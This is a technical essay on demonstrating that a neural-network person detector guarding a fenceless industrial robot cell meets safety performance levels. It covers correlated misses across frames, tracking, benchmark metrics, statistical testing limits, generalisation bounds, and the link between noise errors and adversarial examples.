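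To see why this happens in general, let *q* be the probability that the detector misses a particular entrant in a single frame. It may be 0.1% for someone walking upright in a yellow vest and 90% for someone crouching behind a trolley. If the frames are independent for any given person, the detector misses that person in all *k* frames with probability *q*ᵏ. The probability of a miss on demand is the average of this over everybody who enters, and it is never smaller than the average miss rate raised to the same power:

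$$p = \overline{q^{\,k}} \;\geq\; \left(\overline{q}\right)^{k}$$

The bar stands for the average. The two sides are equal for more than one frame only if everyone is equally hard to detect. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Raising *q* to the fifth power makes small values negligible but barely changes values close to 1, so a few people who are very hard to detect outweigh all the easy ones. In the extreme case where the detector always misses 1% of people and never misses the rest, its per-frame miss rate and its probability of a miss on demand are both 1%, however many frames there are.

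The table compares four detectors with the same per-frame miss rate of 1%, each with five frames per entry and four entries an hour.

| How the missed frames are distributed | Probability of a miss on demand | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit for PL d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all entrants | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,500 times lower |
| Half of the entrants are never missed, the others in 2% of frames | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 160 times lower |
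| One entrant in 10,000 always missed, the rest equally difficult | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 400 times higher |
| 1% of entrants always missed, the others never | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻² | 40,000 times higher |

The last detector would miss somebody about once a day. A detector with a per-frame miss rate of 1% could therefore give almost perfect protection, almost none, or anything in between.

A miss counts as persistent if it lasts until the deadline, so even a short-lived cause can be enough. Someone who turns sideways with a box may be hidden for only one second, but the cell's deadline is half a second. A larger protected zone would help, because people would have more time to turn, straighten up or step out from behind the trolley before they reached the arm. But it would also take up some of the floor space that the plant removed the fence to regain.

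A printed patch can be dangerous without working in every frame. If it hides the wearer in 90% of frames and misses are independent between frames, the detector has a 59% probability of missing that person five frames in a row. For a patch that works in half the frames, the probability is 3%.

Persistent misses can also continue from one entry to the next. The average of one entrant in 10,000 may come from a single employee whom the network does not detect in their work clothes. If that employee enters a cell four times an hour, the robot fails to stop all four times, while it stops for their colleagues. The average PFH over all the manufacturer's cells could be the same as if the misses were spread evenly, even though this employee is in danger at every entry.

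### How strongly do misses in neighbouring frames go together?

Researchers who build *trackers*, programs that follow an object from frame to frame, have known for some time that independence is a poor assumption. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, so it must be correlated over time. The paper gives each object an extra yes-or-no property, "detectable", which tends to carry over to the next frame. Independent misses are then the special case in which the previous frame has no influence. The team knew of no earlier probabilistic tracker that included this correlation, though they considered it simple to add.

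A simplified version of their model gives the designer something to measure. Let *r* be the probability that the detector misses a person in a frame, given that it missed them in the previous one. If nothing before the previous frame matters, the probability of five misses in a row is

$$p = 0.01 \times r^4$$

With independent frames, *r* is 1% and *p* is again 10⁻¹⁰. If half of the misses continue into the next frame, *r* is 50% and *p* rises to 6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³ dangerous misses per hour. To stay within the limit for PL d, *r* has to be below about 7%.

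A developer can easily count this in a video, but passing such a check would not prove much. In the cell where one entrant in 10,000 is invisible to the network, *r* is only about 2%. The simplified model predicts 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous misses per hour, well within PL e, but the true rate is 4 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly half of the misses that follow another miss are still coincidences, and these obscure the few people the detector never finds. A model that uses only the previous frame treats another miss as equally likely after four misses as after one, even though someone the detector has missed four times is almost certainly one of those people.

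The developer should therefore count whole entries rather than frames or pairs of frames. Each recorded entry gives one result: whether the network detected the person at least once before the deadline. The developer then doesn't have to assume that frames are independent, but has far fewer data points, and testing against a target of one miss in four million entries would take a very large number of recordings.

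A high frame rate can make a small sample look large. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 images, but if four people each enter once for a few seconds, the sample contains only four people.

### What tracking can repair

Many misses are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds throughout a sequence except in a particular frame. The researchers looked for drops in the *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 that the detector gives each detection. The score had to be below 0.6 and at most 90% of the preceding frame's score, with scores of at least 0.5 in the frames before and after. A rule that carries detections over from the last frame can bridge such gaps. By definition, however, the network detected the object just before the gap, so the robot would already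 have stopped.

A tracker can bridge longer gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped one. Its tracker keeps a detected object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses after that lead to a crash. Such a car can therefore tolerate long interruptions, but only if the detector has found the stopped car at least once, because the tracker can't keep an object that the detector has never found.

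In the robot cell, a tracker therefore does little for a person whom the network misses from the moment of entry. It matters more for someone who walks in upright, which stops the robot, and then crouches to tie a shoe. At ten frames a second and with a limit of nine misses, the tracker would drop the worker after 0.9 seconds of misses. If the robot restarts automatically once the zone appears empty, it starts moving with the worker still in the zone. The designer can prevent this by requiring someone to press a reset button outside the zone before the robot restarts.

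Remembering objects for longer can also prolong false detections. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) uses an event camera, a sensor that reports brightness changes at each pixel, to recover vehicles that an ordinary detector had found and then lost. The researchers warn of this side effect. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a vehicle once, noise in the event data may sustain the false detection over the following frames. In the robot cell, that would cause longer unnecessary stops, and staff who are tired of them may try to bypass the safeguard.

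Tracking can also mislead a developer who uses it to search for errors. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares the objects in a tracker's memory with the detector's current output. If the tracker predicts an object and no detection overlaps it by at least 50%, the method flags a possible miss. This saves a great deal of manual labelling, although tracker failures "can be common" and cause false alarms. But the method only works if the detector has found the object at some point. Errors gathered this way would include many brief misses and hardly any people the detector never found, so a developer who estimated *r* from them would get a value that is too low.

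### Why a benchmark score is not a miss on demand

Developers usually begin with a published score. Si and colleagues take their 90.2% from a general object detection benchmark, where it is the *average precision* for finding people. Average precision combines *recall*, the share of people the detector finds, with *precision*, the share of its reports that are correct, over a range of confidence thresholds. It is not the probability of detecting a person in one frame, and Si and colleagues state that they are assuming it is valid for each detection. The miss rate is one minus the recall at the threshold the installed system will use. Lowering that threshold makes the detector miss fewer people but also stop the robot unnecessarily more often.

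Benchmarks also check where the detector places the person. They compare the detector's rectangle with the correct one and divide the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. If the ratio is below a set value, often 50%, the detection counts as an error. Si and colleagues point out that a high value turns acceptable detections into errors, while a low one accepts rectangles far from the real position. In the robot cell, a badly placed rectangle still stops the robot if it lies in the protected zone. If it lies just outside, the controller does not stop the robot, and the person's entry is a dangerous miss even though the benchmark may count the detection as a success.

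The miss rate also depends on which people a benchmark counts. Evaluations of pedestrian detectors commonly leave out people who appear very small or are mostly hidden, because even human annotators find them difficult, but a detector is likely to miss these people persistently. A benchmark may also include many misses that would not matter in use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* treats a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest in front of the car. Si and colleagues want separate figures for different distances, since a car needs 10 metres to brake from 30 kilometres an hour and 29 metres from 50. For the robot cell, the equivalent would be a miss rate for people in the first 80 centimetres of the zone, where they are during the five frames that matter.

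Even a miss rate measured in the right kind of hall may be per person rather than per frame. In April 2026, Kurzidem and colleagues published a per-person miss rate of about 25% for hard cases. Their detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 marked people in the test set, which averages three people per frame. When three people stand in the zone and the network finds two, the robot stops and all three are safe. The danger arises when the network finds nobody in an occupied frame, and the published totals do not show how often that happened. If the misses were independent, it would happen in only about 1.6% of frames with three people. For someone who enters alone, the full 25% applies.

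## Can testing demonstrate a miss rate that low?

For PL d, the detector in the robot cell may miss at most one entry in four million. Nobody can tell from the network's parameters whether it meets that limit, so the natural test is to have people walk in and count the misses. Because the limit is so low, the tester hopes to count none and has to decide beforehand how many entries without a miss are enough to show that the detector meets it.

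### Twelve million entries without a miss

If a detector misses each entrant with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets through *n* entries without a miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The tester chooses *n* so that a detector exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-q)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

A worse detector has an even smaller chance. Engineers call this 95% confidence that the miss probability is below *q*. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) contrasts this confidence with a 95% probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

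The table applies the rule to a cell with four entries an hour in continuous operation.

| Level | Permitted probability of a miss on demand | Entries needed without a miss | Time in one cell | Time in 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| PL b | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 million | 34 years | 13 days |
| PL c | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 million | 114 years | 42 days |
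| PL d | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 340 years | 125 days |
| PL e | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

The test takes 3/*L* hours however busy the cell is, where *L* is the PFH limit, because ten times the traffic brings ten times as many entries but also lowers the permitted miss probability tenfold. Running a single cell for a year without missing anybody is not enough to demonstrate even PL a.

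The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. If its true miss probability is half the permitted value, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 12 million entries without a miss. At a tenth of the permitted value, the chance is 74%. Allowing for one miss raises the number of entries needed to 19 million.

A large manufacturer could test a thousand cells for 125 days, although the cells would have to keep their fences or light curtains during the test. A smaller company could stage entries more often than they occur in use. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how much this can shorten testing. In their example, the system's probability of failure in ten hours must be at most 10⁻⁹, and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing takes over a million years if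 the system receives ten inputs a second in use, but 32 years if it receives one an hour.

The robot cell is a slow system of this kind when measured by entries. If somebody walked in every ten seconds, day and night, the PL d test would take just under four years. A computer replaying recorded entries at ten per second would need two weeks, but somebody would first have to record 12 million different entries.

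### Frames and retrained networks

A camera running at ten frames a second records 12 million frames in two weeks, but neighbouring frames are not independent, so only the 1,300 or so entries count as trials. If the detector missed none of them, the tester can claim a miss probability below about 0.2%. That limit is about nine thousand times higher than the one for PL d.

Entries may not be independent either. Suppose the 1,300 entries come from 20 employees who wear the same work clothes every day. The test then has only 20 trials for estimating what share of workers in general the detector persistently overlooks, and even if it detects all 20 employees, that share could be as high as 14%.

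Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume independence when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to a neutral state between them. They also calculate the effect of dependence between tests. In the most extreme case, every test repeats the result of the one before, so a system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ has an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

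They also consider an assessor who is only 5% sure that the tests are positively correlated. As tests without a failure accumulate, this assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because even a good system fails occasionally. After enough tests without a failure, the likelier explanation is that the tests repeated one another or were too easy, or that failures went unnoticed.

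A flawless run is also evidence only about the network that produced it. IEC 61508-7 contains a method for estimating failure probabilities from earlier use, but Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, stress that it requires exactly the same software. Retraining may change every parameter. If the detector misses a crouching worker after eight million entries and the developers retrain it with more pictures of crouching people, the earlier entries don't count as earlier use of the retrained network.

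Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an older result that it is stricter to keep a failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In their example, a program needs 4,602 demands without a failure to pass. With one failure on record, it needs 9,229 in total, so it always has to complete more demands after the repair than it would if the count restarted. Even this rule is too lenient if the repair made the program worse.

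The developers can run a second test without collecting new data by replaying the eight million recorded entries to the new network. The replay counts as a fresh test only if nobody used those entries for training or for choosing between versions. The entry with the crouching worker no longer qualifies, because the developers changed the network in response to it. If they repeat this cycle often enough, the network will become fitted to the recordings and will score better on them than it performs in the cell.

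### The classic limits

Two papers from 1993 dominate this subject. One is Butler and Finelli's. The other is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, which deals with what an observer can infer from perfect operation. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

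$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A year without a miss therefore gives an even chance that the next year will also have none, and a one in eleven chance that the next ten years will have none. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without a miss, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must practically believe in those odds before testing starts.

Debugging does not remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose developers corrected a fault after every failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds frequent faults first, so each later correction removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Developers of a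 person detector should expect a similar pattern. They may discover in the first month that it misses crouching people, and perhaps years later that it misses people in the fire protection suit.

Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and conclude that nobody can establish them by testing. At about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the rate they consider for aircraft, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure. PL e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts it in their ultrareliable region. The band for PL d lies in what they call moderate reliability, so their conclusion does not rule out the test with a thousand cells.

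According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 software, but IEC 61508-7 recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

If testing cannot demonstrate a low enough miss rate, the assessor can look at how the developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this can make up for the missing test evidence. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and the assessor knew nothing else, the probability that the eleventh would meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%. Few processes have even that much of a record, and nobody knows how similar two pieces of software must be to count as part of the same series.

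In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the 1993 paper set no fixed limit to what testing can show, though many readers took it to set one, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system and the money available for tests, and faster computers that emulate the system have moved it. They add that other doubts then matter more, especially about the *test oracle*, which gives the tester the right answer for each test.

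In the robot cell, a missed person leaves no trace in the detector's output, so the tester needs independent evidence that a person was there. No one can watch 12 million recordings, so the oracle would probably be another sensor, such as a light curtain at the edge of the zone. A second neural network might overlook the same crouching worker as the detector, and the tester would then record an empty floor and no miss.

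### Partial beliefs and their worst case

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor's knowledge of how the developers worked goes into a *prior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. But a complete distribution contains far more detail than anyone can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires only a few statements, for example that the assessor is 90% sure the failure probability is below 10⁻³. The calculation then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable result among all those consistent with these statements.

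Salako and Muhammad show how much difference this makes. Their example uses a modest claim, that there is a 99% probability that the next 46 demands, about half a day's traffic in the robot cell, will all succeed. An assessor who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely needs the 4,602 successful demands mentioned above. An assessor who states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges, using the same figures as before, needs between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end. So in the first case, details of the prior that the assessor might have been unable to defend replaced roughly nine tenths of the testing. For some choices of ranges, a single failure makes the claim impossible to prove, no matter how long the system runs without another.

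For a short conventional program, the assessor may be able to state some probability that it contains no faults. A long run without failures then raises worst-case confidence towards certainty. This argument does not work for a neural person detector, because nobody seriously believes that it never makes errors. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability often remains infeasible. Conservative inference can help only if the assessor's prior statements strongly influence the result, and it is hard to see what would justify such statements for a newly trained network.

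### Test sets as quota samples

All these calculations assume that the tester draws entries at random from the operational profile, which developers of image recognition seldom do. They typically choose categories, such as people standing, crouching and carrying boxes, and fill each with pictures from the internet or their own cameras. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that pollsters call this a *quota sample*. Even if such a sample resembles the population in every respect the developers considered, it can differ in all others.

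Their argument rests on a formula from survey statistics for the error of an estimated accuracy:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \overline{\rho^2} \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

Here *N* is the number of images the model could meet, *n* is the number in the test set, and σ² measures how much the model's correctness varies between images. The error depends most on ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model is right about it. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its square averages about 1/*N*. This cancels the *N* in the next factor, so the error shrinks as the test set grows. If easy images are more likely to be in the test set, *N* does not cancel. With a correlation of 0.1, a test set containing half of all possible images would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 100 images chosen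 at random.

Real test sets contain far less than half of all images, and for such tiny fractions the formula gives only a useless upper limit on the estimate's error, 50 percentage points, whatever the size of the set. A quota sample therefore comes with no guarantee, though its estimate may still be accurate. To show that such estimates are wrong, Goldman and Tsotsos rely on experiments, including one in which well-known classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had gathered by the same procedure as the originals.

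An error bar from a quota sample therefore reflects how the developers collected pictures and does not apply to the factory. Weighting the categories by their real shares only partly helps. If the crouching people in the test were colleagues who knew the camera was on, they may have crouched more visibly than a worker looking for a dropped screw, and weighting cannot correct for that. The developers would also need a random sample of entries to know the real shares, and they did not have one.

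### One workplace, recorded continuously

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception that suits the robot cell rather well. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and X-rays change little from one year to the next, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. The camera above the cell likewise stays in one place, under the same lamps, and sees mostly the same people. If it records continuously, the owner has every entry of the past year, including those nobody would have thought to stage. (The recorder must not depend on the detector. If it saves only clips in which the network found somebody, every miss disappears from the sample.)

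The assumption that next year will resemble last year is far more plausible for one cell than for all the streets a car may drive through, and the owner can check parts of it, such as the lighting and the staff's clothing. But one cell collects only about 35,000 entries in a year, enough to support a claim of roughly one miss in 12,000 entries. To support a claim of one miss in 12 million, the manufacturer has to pool data from a thousand cells, and the sample then represents the average cell rather than any particular one.

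Suppose one of the thousand cells is in a badly lit corner, where the detector misses one person in 10,000, which is 400 times the permitted probability. People enter this cell 12,000 times during the 125-day test, and the chance that the detector misses none of them is 30%. The fleet may therefore pass although the detector in that cell does not even meet PL a. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by comparing conditions between cells and setting limits for light, mounting height and clothing, but must then argue that these are the conditions that matter.

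### The part of the work nobody tested

The same arithmetic applies to rare situations within one cell. Let *u* be the share of entries that the test did not cover, perhaps because a cleaning crew comes at night, when the recorder was off. The overall probability of a miss is

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,p_{\text{untested}}$$

If the crew makes up 0.1% of entries and the detector misses the crew 1% of the time, the second term is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, which is 40 times the limit for PL d even if the detector never misses anybody else. A tester who knows nothing about the untested entries has to assume that the detector could miss all of them. Untested entries can then make up at most one in four million, and hardly anyone can know that they are that rare.

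Once the tester has identified the gap, closing it takes comparatively little testing. Because the cleaners account for only one entry in a thousand, a miss probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ among them would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total. That contribution would use up the whole allowance for PL d and leave nothing for everyone else. About 12,000 entries by cleaners without a miss would demonstrate a miss probability that low, whereas a tester who samples blindly would need 12 million entries to include as many cleaners. Knowing the conditions under which the detector might fail can thus save a great deal of testing, but it does not help with conditions nobody has thought of.

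### Generalisation bounds

Kaindl and Kramer propose to use a theoretical result in addition to measured errors. A *generalisation error bound* limits a model's true error rate by its error rate on the training data plus a margin:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h) \leq \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h) + f(H, D, \delta)$$

*H* is the set of all models that training could have produced, *h* is any one of them, and *D* is the training data. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is attractive because it covers every model in *H* at once, including the one that training selects because it fits the data well. The zero-failure rule does not account for this selection, so it needs data that was not used in training. Kaindl and Kramer propose using the bound in the hazard analysis of the whole system, much as a designer uses the failure rate of a contactor.

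A simple version shows what the extra generality costs. A given model with an error rate of *q* gets all *n* training examples right with a probability of about e^(−*qn*). If *H* contains |*H*| models, the probability that any model that bad does so is at most |*H*| times as large. Keeping this below 5% requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln |H| + 3}{q}$$

This is the zero-failure rule with an extra term. A small network with a million parameters of eight bits each can take 2^(8,000,000) forms, so ln |*H*| is about 5.5 million. For PL d, the developers would need about 2 × 10¹³ independent entries instead of 12 million. Researchers have found much tighter bounds for neural networks, for example by showing that a network can be compressed into a simpler one. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer reported that these bounds still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. They considered the bounds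 useful for choosing between models but expected figures suitable for safety analysis only in the future.

A tighter bound would still depend on the assumption that the training examples and the images in use come independently from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add difficult cases whenever the bound is too high, and they acknowledge that this may violate the assumption. They suggest defining the domain in which the model is competent and having the model abstain outside it. Goldman and Tsotsos object that a car on a motorway cannot switch off its perception whenever an image looks unfamiliar. A robot can stop, though some production is lost. But the program that detects unfamiliar images can also err, and measuring how often it misses one requires another test on a representative sample.

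## Do adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors in noise?

Sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so a detector that finds a standing worker in most frames may miss the same worker in a few. Ford and colleagues expect a network with such occasional errors to have adversarial examples too, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, even a low error rate in noise means that some error lies very close to the original picture. They prove part of this for every network and support the rest with measurements on a few.

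### The distance to a flat boundary

A noisy copy of a picture *x*₀ has an independent random amount added to each of its *n* values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 typically shifts each value by about 25 of its 255 steps, and the picture looks grainy but still shows the same thing. For a picture that the network gets right, the *noise error rate* μ is the share of its noisy copies that the network gets wrong.

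Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers near *x*₀ is flat, as it is for a linear model. The error set is then a *half-space*, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Noise parallel to the plane changes nothing, so all that matters is how far the noise pushes the picture straight towards it. That push follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. A noisy copy is wrong if the push exceeds the distance *d* from *x*₀ to the plane, which gives

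$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ(*t*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, because one value in a hundred falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The minus sign in the formula makes the distance positive.

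Ford and colleagues work through an error rate of 1% in noise with σ = 0.1. The nearest error then lies at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The noise moves a picture much further, typically by σ√*n*. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, *n* is 3,072 and the noise typically moves a picture by 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over all the values shifts each by about one step out of 255, which nobody would notice.

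In three dimensions, the same noise would move a point by only 0.17, and an error at 0.23 would be unsurprising. The gap arises because almost all of the noise in a high-dimensional space runs parallel to the plane and has no effect, while an attacker puts the entire change into the direction perpendicular to it. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already derived bounds that link robustness to random noise with worst-case robustness. These bounds depend on how strongly the network's boundary curves.

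### What holds for any network

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, but a theorem from the 1970s covers error sets of any shape. The oldest *isoperimetric inequality* states that, of all plots of land with the same area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in a set. Of all error sets that contain the same share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space has the fewest copies within any given distance of it. For an error rate below one half, it follows that

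$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\leq\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the half-space formula. If a network errs on 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of all copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, and for detectors as well as classifiers.

Sensor noise rarely meets the theorem's assumptions, since it may be stronger in some pixels than in others or correlated between neighbouring ones. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the inequality to such cases, as long as the noise is still normally distributed. For straight-line distances, the largest standard deviation in any direction then replaces σ.

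The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean picture *x*₀ to its nearest error. Suppose a network is right about every picture within 5.7 of *x*₀ and wrong about everything further away. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies land outside this sphere. The typical copy lies 5.54 from *x*₀ and so only 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's bound, but the clean picture is 5.7 from an error. Real networks are unlikely to have such an error set, but only measurements can rule it out.

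This gap matters less for a camera than for a benchmark, because the network in the robot cell receives only noisy images of the scene, and the inequality describes such images.

The second, more important condition is that μ must be the error rate on noisy copies of one picture, not an average over many pictures. Suppose the detector always misses one particular person in ten million, and noise never makes it miss anybody else. Its average error rate is 10⁻⁷, but the inequality implies nothing about adversarial examples for the other people. Ford and colleagues found that the errors in their networks did not come from just a few bad pictures. For a network trained and tested in noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand.

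### Predicted and measured distances

The researchers tested how well the flat-boundary formula describes clean pictures. They used three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained on noisy pictures, and one, released by another group, trained on adversarial examples. They also used two networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the picture.

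Most pictures lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, with errors further away than the formula predicts from its noise error rate. However, the search stopped at a distance of 1, so the plots cannot show how far the most robust pictures were from an error.

Three individual cases make the comparison concrete. The third column of figures is calculated from the formula.

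| Picture | σ | Share of noisy copies with this error | Predicted distance | Distance found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph mistaken for a frog | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, any error | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda mistaken for a miniature poodle | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |

The predictions are within about a third of the distances found, although noisy copies of the panda typically lie 31.4 from the original. (For the frog, Ford and colleagues report a prediction of 0.081, which does not match their formula.)

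The panda also shows that modelling the boundary as a single plane can be too simple. When the researchers searched for any wrong answer instead of a poodle, they found an error at a distance of only 0.024, where the network took the panda for an indri, a kind of lemur. A flat boundary that close would turn 38% of the noisy copies into errors. Either the network confused noisy pandas with indris far more often than with poodles, or the boundary there curves away from the picture. The researchers show other cases in which the nearest error and a randomly found one belong to different classes.

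More direct evidence, which needs no formula, comes from the second picture in the table. The researchers collected a large number of noisy copies of it that the network got wrong and averaged them. Averaging largely cancelled the noise that differed from copy to copy and kept any noise the copies had in common. The network still got the average wrong, though it was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. Random testing and averaging had produced something close to an adversarial example without any search for a direction of attack.

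The researchers also tested the isoperimetric bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for an error near each copy. For all five networks, the median distances to these errors were close to the maximum that the bound allows, though this result depends on the quality of the search. Adversarial training had moved errors further away on CIFAR-10, mainly because it had lowered the error rate in noise.

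### Training on noise and training on attacks

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have a common cause, a remedy for one should help against the other. Developers can add random noise to the training pictures or use *adversarial training*, in which they search for adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right answers for them. Ford and colleagues found that each method increased both the noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, though noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

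They then applied a benchmark of 15 common image disturbances, each at five strengths. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network got right, averaged over the strengths.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the benchmark, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise (random variation as in weak light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
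| Blur as if through frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both methods help on average but make the network much worse in fog and at low contrast. In the strongest fog, accuracy falls from 77% with ordinary training to 44% with adversarial training and 38% with noise training. At the lowest contrast, the noise-trained network gets 19% of pictures right, compared with 86% for the ordinary one. In a plant with steam or a weak lamp, a detector could therefore perform worse after its developers had reduced its errors in noise.

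Even the accuracy gained by training on noise can be fragile. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of strongly noisy pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% on JPEG copies of such pictures, although people can barely see the difference. A noise error rate measured on raw frames may therefore be worthless if the camera in the plant sends compressed video.

The link between the two kinds of error helps expose defences that do not work. Many proposed defences alter the picture before it enters the network, for example by rounding pixel values, compressing it, or resizing it at random. Several of these only flatten the network's response to small changes, so the usual search for an attack has no direction to follow, but the errors remain. Ford and colleagues tested six such methods and found that none improved accuracy in noise. If the defences had moved the errors farther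 from the original pictures, the error rate in noise should have fallen too. They therefore recommend testing new defences in noise, which also takes much less computation than searching for the worst case.

The test can reject a defence that works within its limits. On MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network resisted small changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary one. At σ = 0.3, it got 78% of digits right, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. When the researchers blackened random pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81%. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white. A small change to a nearly black pixel then has no effect, while a large one turns it white. The error set therefore resembles the invented sphere more than a half-space, with a safe region around the clean picture and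 many errors beyond it.

### Later tests

The experiments date from 2019, and newer ones support only part of the findings. The broadest of these, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared 229 classifiers on seven image collections. Some of the classifiers are vision transformers, a type of network that Ford's group did not test. In most cases, adversarial training reduced errors under random disturbance even more than methods designed for that purpose, though it somewhat lowered accuracy on clean images. Networks trained for random disturbance remained easier to attack than adversarially trained ones.

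The flat-boundary formula gives one reason for this asymmetry. Reducing the error rate at σ = 0.1 a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the nearest error only from a distance of 0.23 to 0.37. A developer can therefore greatly reduce errors in noise while making attacks only slightly harder.

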